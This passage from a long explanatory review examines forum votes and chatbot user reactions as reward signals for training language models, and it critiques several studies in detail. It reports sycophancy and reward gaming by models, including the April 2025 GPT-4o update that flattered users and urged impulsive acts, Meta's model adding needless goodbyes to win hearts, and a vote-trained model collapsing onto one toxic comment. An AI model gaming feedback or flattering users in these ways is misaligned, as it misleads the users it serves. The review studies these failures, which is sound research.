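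Two of those increases look suspicious because the models ended with almost the same score. The smallest Pythia model scored −5.435 and the 1-billion-parameter model scored −5.436, although the second is about 14 times as large and the two had started almost 6 points apart. Their stereotype scores after the same training are identical, at −0.321. Both models may have collapsed into similar output, or there may be an error in the evaluation. The increase for the largest Pythia model shows no similar sign of a problem.

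The TruthfulQA scores are also hard to interpret. Researchers usually report the percentage of correct answers, but these scores are negative and look like log probabilities, and the paper doesn't define them. If they measure the probability a model assigns to the reference answers, a drop could mean only that the model now writes in a different style and assigns less probability to all of them, true or false.

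Scott and Roberts considered whether PPO had made the models forget facts. They rejected this because MMLU scores changed by at most 1 point with chat prompts and 3 points with Reddit prompts. This argument works for the Falcon and Llama models, but the Pythia models had scored below 0.25 even before PPO, which is the score expected from guessing among four options, so MMLU could not show whether they had forgotten anything.

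KARMA concludes that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy, since truthfulness fell even when the language models saw no Reddit text. This is plausible, because voters often can't tell whether a confident comment is true. But the experiment lacks the control needed to show it, which is a PPO run on the same chat prompts with random scores or a reward from another source, such as paid ratings. Without that control, the drop in truthfulness could be a side effect of PPO on these prompts.

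Truthfulness scores can fall without any vote-based reward. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 232,000 Reddit samples. The share of TruthfulQA questions on which it preferred the true answer fell from 36.6 to about 21 per cent. Fine-tuning on posts by AI agents on Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit, caused a comparable drop. Brach and colleagues attribute the loss to social media text in general, although they didn't compare it with other kinds of text. Their result may help explain the drops with Reddit prompts, but it can't explain the ones with chat prompts.

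Training for an audience's approval can make a model more or less truthful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles, using the choices of a simulated audience as feedback. With their stronger training method, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for Llama. Qwen, the model that became less truthful, also gained about three times as much approval as Llama.

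### Adding the subreddit and the time

In another experiment, Scott and Roberts gave the reward model the subreddit's name and the date and time of posting. Its AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.772 and its F1 score from 0.717 to 0.752. They then used this reward model to train two of the language models.

| Measure | Falcon 1B: before | Without metadata | With metadata | Pythia 1B: before | Without metadata | With metadata |
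|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Stereotypes (lower is better) | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

The more accurate reward model produced worse results in six of the eight comparisons, including all four for Falcon. Pythia improved on toxicity and sycophancy, but its toxicity score of −0.018 makes little sense because the other scores on that test look like averages of probabilities, which can't be negative. The paper reports no TruthfulQA results for this experiment.

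Scott and Roberts explain the result as shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy clue that works only on its training data. Suppose that replies usually pass the 40 per cent bar in a friendly hobby forum and usually fail in a large news forum. A reward model can then predict many labels from the forum alone. Its accuracy on Reddit rises, but it learns less about the tone and relevance that a chatbot's replies need.

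One weakness of this explanation is that Kumar and colleagues could often identify a subreddit from the question alone. Even with the name removed, the first reward model may have inferred the subreddit from the question and used the same shortcut.

Metadata can also have the opposite effect, because a reward model that knows the posting time can attribute a comment's low score to lateness instead of penalising the phrases that late comments tend to contain. To use this model in PPO, a developer would give it the same posting time and community for every answer.

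That points to a simpler explanation for KARMA's result. UltraChat conversations have no subreddit or Reddit posting time, and Scott and Roberts don't explain what they entered in those fields. If they left the fields empty or made up values, only the second reward model was scoring a kind of input absent from its training data. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where the community's name helped, every test question came from a real subreddit.

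*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers another possible reason. It proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the language model's answers get nearly equal scores. A reward model that relies on the subreddit would produce such scores, since the subreddit is the same for every answer to a prompt. But slow learning should leave a model roughly unchanged, and Falcon's toxicity rose from 0.058 to 0.100.

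The experiment therefore shows that better prediction of votes doesn't guarantee a better reward, but it doesn't show why. Repeating it on Reddit prompts with their true metadata would separate the effect of shortcut learning from that of missing metadata.

### Votes reduced to positive or negative

An older study, *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022), used an even simpler label. It trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 4 million Reddit comments, with a reward of 10 for a comment whose votes were positive and 0 for one whose votes were negative. Snell and colleagues chose this label because vote counts vary enormously with the size of a subreddit, whereas the sign doesn't depend on size. The drawback is that a comment with 2 votes counts as much as one with 2,000.

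Unlike PPO, their method learns only from existing comments. It estimates $Q(h,a)$, the reward to expect if the text so far, $h$, continues with the token $a$, and $V(h)$, the reward to expect from $h$ in general. When the model writes, each token's probability changes according to

$$\pi(a\mid h)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{\,k\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an ordinary model of Reddit comments. Tokens that tend to lead to upvotes become more probable, and a larger $k$ makes the effect stronger. The next table shows what happened as Snell and colleagues increased $k$. A separate vote-trained classifier awarded the rewards, and entropy measures the variety of the comments.

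| Setting | Average reward (maximum 10) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.87 | 127.7 |
| $k=1$ | 6.29 | 39.1 |
| $k=4$ | 7.47 | 7.9 |
| $k=8$ | 9.05 | 1.6 |
| $k=32$ | 9.83 | 0.2 |

An entropy of 0.2 is equivalent to choosing between 1.2 equally likely comments. The model had almost reached the maximum reward by writing practically the same comment every time.

That comment was moderately toxic, according to a filter that scored harmless text 0, moderately toxic text −5 and toxic text −10. The vote-trained models scored exactly −5.00 with no variation, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged −3.51. This shows that a vote-based reward offers no protection if the highest-scoring text happens to be toxic. It doesn't establish that votes generally favour toxicity, because the score may describe only one or two comments.

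Snell and colleagues tried to check the vote rewards with human raters but found the raters' judgements unreliable. They didn't see the conversations and didn't necessarily know what Reddit users like, and many of the comments were as short as "Yes" or "Thank you". The only evidence that the comments would win votes therefore comes from another model trained on votes.

### Votes on replies to people in crisis

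In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used votes for a more sensitive task, helping volunteers write supportive replies on r/SuicideWatch, a closely moderated subreddit for people in crisis. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 42,503 well-received comments, then trained it with DPO on 4,390 pairs. In the pairs based only on votes, the winner came from the top 2 per cent of comments by score and the loser from the bottom 15 per cent, with at least 15 votes between them. In other pairs, the loser was a reply that the fine-tuned model had written.

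Paid raters then scored replies from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

| Quality | Reddit comments | GPT-5-nano | Model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

The small model nearly matched GPT-5-nano, and an organisation can run it on its own computers without sending private messages to an outside company. But Kim and colleagues didn't ask raters to score the pre-DPO model, so the ratings don't show how much the vote-based pairs contributed. The ratings also cast doubt on some of those pairs, because raters strongly preferred the model's replies over Reddit comments, while the added pairs had trained it to prefer the best comments over its own replies. Rosset and colleagues saw a similar conflict when raters preferred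 ChatGPT's answers over top-voted human ones.

Kim and colleagues turned the ratings into 675 new pairs and trained the model further. In a second round of ratings, it scored 135 per cent higher than Reddit comments for practical guidance, up from 77 per cent in the first. Much of that increase came from lower ratings for the Reddit comments, which fell from 2.28 to 1.80. GPT-5-nano, which raters also scored in both rounds, is a steadier reference. The model's deficit to GPT-5-nano in practical guidance shrank from 0.35 to 0.08 points, but its small lead in empathy didn't grow, and its deficit in safety grew from 0.05 to 0.10. Direct ratings seem to have helped mainly with practical guidance, where training on votes had left the largest gap.

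More practical advice could also bring risks. On CounselBench, a separate test of 100 counselling questions, GPT-4.1 scored the model 0.10 for unsolicited medical advice and scored GPT-4 0.01.

Kim and colleagues intend the system to assist human volunteers, not to reply on its own. They warn that upvotes may reflect visibility, popularity or what feels good to bystanders rather than what helps the person in distress. The paid raters were bystanders too, so neither the votes nor the ratings measure whether a reply helped the person who asked for support.

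## Clicks, copies and thumbs-up from product users

Companies that run chatbots can collect users' reactions to their models' answers, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a click on the copy button. These reactions are to machine-written text, while votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit are mostly on posts written by people. But very few users react, and those who do may reward an answer for being pleasant.

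### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

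OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new signal had "likely" amplified the sycophancy. The signal had seemed a sensible addition because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

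Besides adding the new thumbs reward, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weight of the thumbs reward or results for a model trained without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem it caused.

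OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a count of thumbs-up, so the test was a poor check on the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems.

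### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight given to hearts from users of its Meta AI chatbot. It trained a reward model to predict the hearts using a million conversations, labelling every response without a heart 0. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, each had the same weight in all three versions. Meta then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

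| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts received | Average helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model trained on experts' comparisons. A drop of 0.25 means experts would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

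Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The third version, which had the largest weight, learned to say goodbye for no reason, in one case repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. But these farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. Per million responses, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts and the third version 1,280. The third version also produced about 21,000 more responses with "bye". If each was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, together they added only about 21 hearts. Most of the other 259 probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed when they read the responses.

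Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom give those a heart. As in KARMA, the feedback was not a good reward even though the model predicted it accurately.

### What silence can mean

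Labelling every response without a heart as a failure is a serious simplification. The user may have disliked the response, been indifferent to it, never read it, or liked it without giving it a heart.

Forum data has the same gap, but forums usually have downvotes and often several answers to one question. A chatbot user typically sees a single answer, so researchers can't control for the topic by comparing answers to the same prompt. The topic matters because people react more in some situations than in others. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A network can predict many of these hearts from the subject alone.

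The lack of pairs does little harm by itself. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers, deleted one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest with yes/no labels. It ranked answers only 3 per cent less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs. But every remaining answer in that test had a label, whereas an answer has none when a chatbot's user doesn't react to it.

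Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, describe the problem for recommender systems, which suggest songs or films. In their model, a click happens only if the user both saw the item and found it relevant. For a chatbot, let $\gamma$ be the chance that a user likes a response, and let $\theta$ be its propensity, the chance that it draws feedback at all. When the only possible feedback is positive, $\theta$ is the chance that a satisfied user reacts. If $y$ is 1 when the user copies the response and 0 otherwise, then

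$$P(y=1)=\theta\gamma$$

A hypothetical chatbot answers programming questions and holds personal conversations. People often copy code into another program, but they rarely copy a kind remark.

| | Programming answers | Personal conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Responses that users liked | 600 | 800 |
| Propensity | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Copies | 300 | 40 |

A reward model that treats no feedback as dislike would learn approval rates of 30 and 4 per cent when the true rates are 60 and 80 per cent, so it would rank the two in the wrong order.

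### Inverse-propensity weighting

The standard correction comes from medical statistics, where researchers have to allow for the fact that some patients are more likely than others to get a treatment. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to recommender systems. It divides each observation by the chance of observing it, so that a reaction from a quiet group counts for more. On average, this recovers the approval rate:

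$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{y}{\theta}\right]=\frac{\theta\gamma}{\theta}=\gamma$$

In the example, 300 copies divided by 0.5 gives 600 liked programming answers, and 40 divided by 0.05 gives 800 liked conversations.

A reward model also needs examples of dislike. Saito and colleagues get them by replacing the label in binary cross-entropy with $y/\theta$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that a user likes the response:

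$$L=-\frac{y}{\theta}\log p-\left(1-\frac{y}{\theta}\right)\log(1-p)$$

Since $y/\theta$ averages to $\gamma$, the expected loss is the same as if the researcher knew what every user thought. Each silent conversation in the example counts as one dislike. Each copied one counts as 20 likes and minus 19 dislikes, which cancels the dislikes counted for the 19 satisfied users who stayed silent. The 40 copies therefore add 800 likes and remove 760 of the 960 dislikes from silent conversations, leaving 200.

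### Small and unknown propensities

The correction is right on average, but a single data set can be far off. The variance of $y/\theta$ is

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\theta}-\gamma\right)$$

which grows without limit as the propensity approaches zero. With 1,000 responses of each type, the estimated approval rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points for programming and 12 for conversations. If the propensity were 0.001, closer to the rate of hearts at Meta, 1,000 conversations would produce 0.8 reactions on average. The estimate would be zero 45 per cent of the time, and otherwise 100 per cent, 200 per cent or more. A response that can't draw feedback has a propensity of zero, and no weight can make up for data that doesn't exist.

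Researchers often limit the weights by clipping, which here means raising any propensity below a chosen minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, each copied conversation counts as 10 likes instead of 20. The standard error falls from 12 points to 6, but the estimated approval rate also falls, from 80 to 40 per cent. This again puts conversations below programming.

The problem is even harder when the propensities are unknown. The data show only the product $\theta\gamma$, so a copy rate of 4 per cent could mean that 80 per cent of users are satisfied and 5 per cent of those copy, or that 8 per cent are satisfied and half of those copy. Schnabel and colleagues distinguish cases where the system decides what people see, so the propensities are known, from cases where users choose and researchers must estimate them. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) notes that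 the correction is guaranteed to work only with the right propensities, and that nobody had a good way to check whether the propensities used for exposure bias were right.

One workaround is to estimate propensity from popularity. In an experiment on song ratings, Saito and colleagues divided each song's clicks by those of the most-clicked song and took the square root. This gave better recommendations than the older methods they tested. In the chatbot example, though, the formula gives programming a propensity of 1 and conversations 0.37, so the estimated approval rates are 30 and 11 per cent. The method can never reverse the order of two totals, because dividing each count by a multiple of its own square root still gives the larger count the larger result.

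### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, March 2026; not the WorldPM team) introduces ImplicitRM, a method that tries to learn propensity and preference together. It trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates the chance $\hat\gamma$ that the user likes a response, and the other estimates the chance $\hat\theta$ that the user is inclined to react. Each response then belongs to one of four groups. The last column gives each group's share of the 960 silent conversations in the example, if both networks are right.

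| Group | User likes the response | User is inclined to react | Observed | Share of silent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy | – |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Silence | 1% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Silence | 79% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Silence | 20% |

Nobody can see which group a silent response belongs to, so ImplicitRM calculates probabilities. The chance that the user liked a silent response is

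$$\frac{\hat\gamma(1-\hat\theta)}{1-\hat\gamma\hat\theta}$$

or 0.79 for the conversations. This becomes a soft label for the preference network, while a copied response gets a label of 1. The propensity network gets soft labels in the same way. Training alternates between updating the labels and updating the networks, which raises a lower bound on the likelihood, the probability that the two networks assign to the observed copies and silences. Nothing is divided by a propensity, so a single copy never counts as 20.

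Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the group probabilities equal the true ones. Their derivation also assumes that, for a given text, liking the response and being inclined to react are independent. The condition on the group probabilities is very hard to meet because the researcher doesn't know the true ones. Suppose training reaches $\hat\gamma=0.08$ and $\hat\theta=0.5$ for the conversations, instead of 0.8 and 0.05. The soft label for silence is then 0.042, and the average label over all 1,000 conversations is 0.08. This equals $\hat\gamma$, so training leaves that estimate unchanged. The likelihood depends only on the product of the two estimates, so it would be the same if the two networks swapped roles.

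The method also treats every copy as approval. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, correcting perfectly for those who leave no feedback would only give a more accurate estimate of how many users like flattery.

### Simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated feedback, although several of them work at the social media company Xiaohongshu. They converted the ratings in three fully rated data sets into likes and dislikes, then hid some of the likes. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true test labels that each reward model explained.

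| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence treated as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best earlier method on each data set | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three data sets, although an earlier method had a smaller average absolute error on two of them. The inverse-propensity method in the table still treated a missing reaction as dislike, which may explain why it did so badly. ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method on UltraFeedback was about 0.65 when users reacted to a tenth of the responses they liked, and about 0.10 when they reacted to nine tenths.

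The simulation leaves out the problem that motivated the method, the difference between programming and conversation. It set the chance of a reaction at 1 for liked responses and 0.5 for disliked ones, then hid or restored positive feedback at random. The 0.5 has no effect on the observed data because a disliked response can't produce a copy, so every liked response was equally likely to draw feedback, whatever its subject. Wang and colleagues found that freezing the propensity network lowered $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646, and concluded that propensities vary between responses. The drop more likely occurred because the frozen network had the wrong values.

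They also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train language models with GRPO. On a test with harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.926 for safety with ImplicitRM, 0.906 with the best alternative and 0.838 when silence counted as dislike. But the hidden labels were ratings of how harmful a response was. Real users react to other things, and Meta's users seldom rewarded a refusal. A convincing test would use real clicks or copies, then ask a random sample of the silent users what they thought.

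### Mouse and eye movements

Mouse and eye movements can show whether a user who leaves no rating read the answer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (June 2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that only 1 to 3 per cent of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They paid 59 workers on Mechanical Turk to ask language models 1,336 questions while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. For 695 of the questions, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose one. The researchers then tried to predict these choices.

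| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55.5% |
| All text, mouse and gaze features | 60.7% |
| The 50 most useful features | 64.2% |
| The same without gaze | 62.7% |
| The same without the mouse | 60.9% |

The text of the answers was a weak guide to workers' preferences because capable models had written both, and obvious errors were rare. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse activity was most informative for long answers, which readers had to scroll through, while gaze mattered more for short ones.

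The 64.2 per cent figure is probably too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 features using all the data, including the choices they later tested on. The 60.7 per cent figure for all features doesn't have this problem, and it is still about 5 points better than text alone. With 695 choices, that lead is about two standard errors. A small group of workers also completed most of the tasks, so the results may not carry over to other people.

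Chang and colleagues also trained eight small language models on the predicted choices, using a version of DPO. An AI judge scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions that used the mouse but not the gaze raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text. Adding the gaze made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19. Training on the workers' actual choices raised the score by only 0.11, perhaps because those choices lacked the confidence estimates that the training method used for the predictions.

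Such a predictor can't replace an ordinary reward model, because it needs data on how someone read the answer, and PPO constantly produces new answers that nobody has read. Recording people's mouse and eye movements without their consent would also invade their privacy, as the researchers acknowledge.

### What forums would need to record

Dividing an answer's votes by the number of people who read it, as in the invented thread about repeated list entries, is inverse-propensity weighting with known exposure. Forums have one advantage over chatbots here, because a researcher comparing two answers to the same question needs only the ratio of their exposures.

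A forum could estimate these ratios with a small experiment. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) did this on a search engine for scientific articles in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one at a random place among the first 21 and recorded how often people clicked on the moved result. Since the article was the same, a lower click rate had to come from its position. The lowest places had a propensity of about 0.12 relative to the top. If a forum did the same and found that answers got 4 votes per 100 visits in first place and 1 in third, each vote for an answer in third place would count as four.

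Rough estimates can still help. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities did little damage, while underestimating them could do a lot. If a researcher is unsure how many people scrolled down to an answer, it is therefore safer to guess high.

Without an experiment, the researcher would need a record of each visit showing the order of the answers and how far the reader scrolled. Public data can supply part of this. Burghardt and colleagues reconstructed the order of answers before each vote, and Stack Overflow displays how often people have viewed a question. But the view count covers the whole page, so it doesn't show how many readers reached the seventh answer. It also includes many visitors who can't vote, while the researcher needs the number of eligible voters who read each answer.

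Even that count would not correct for herding. A forum could measure herding by hiding scores from a random share of visitors and comparing their votes with everyone else's.
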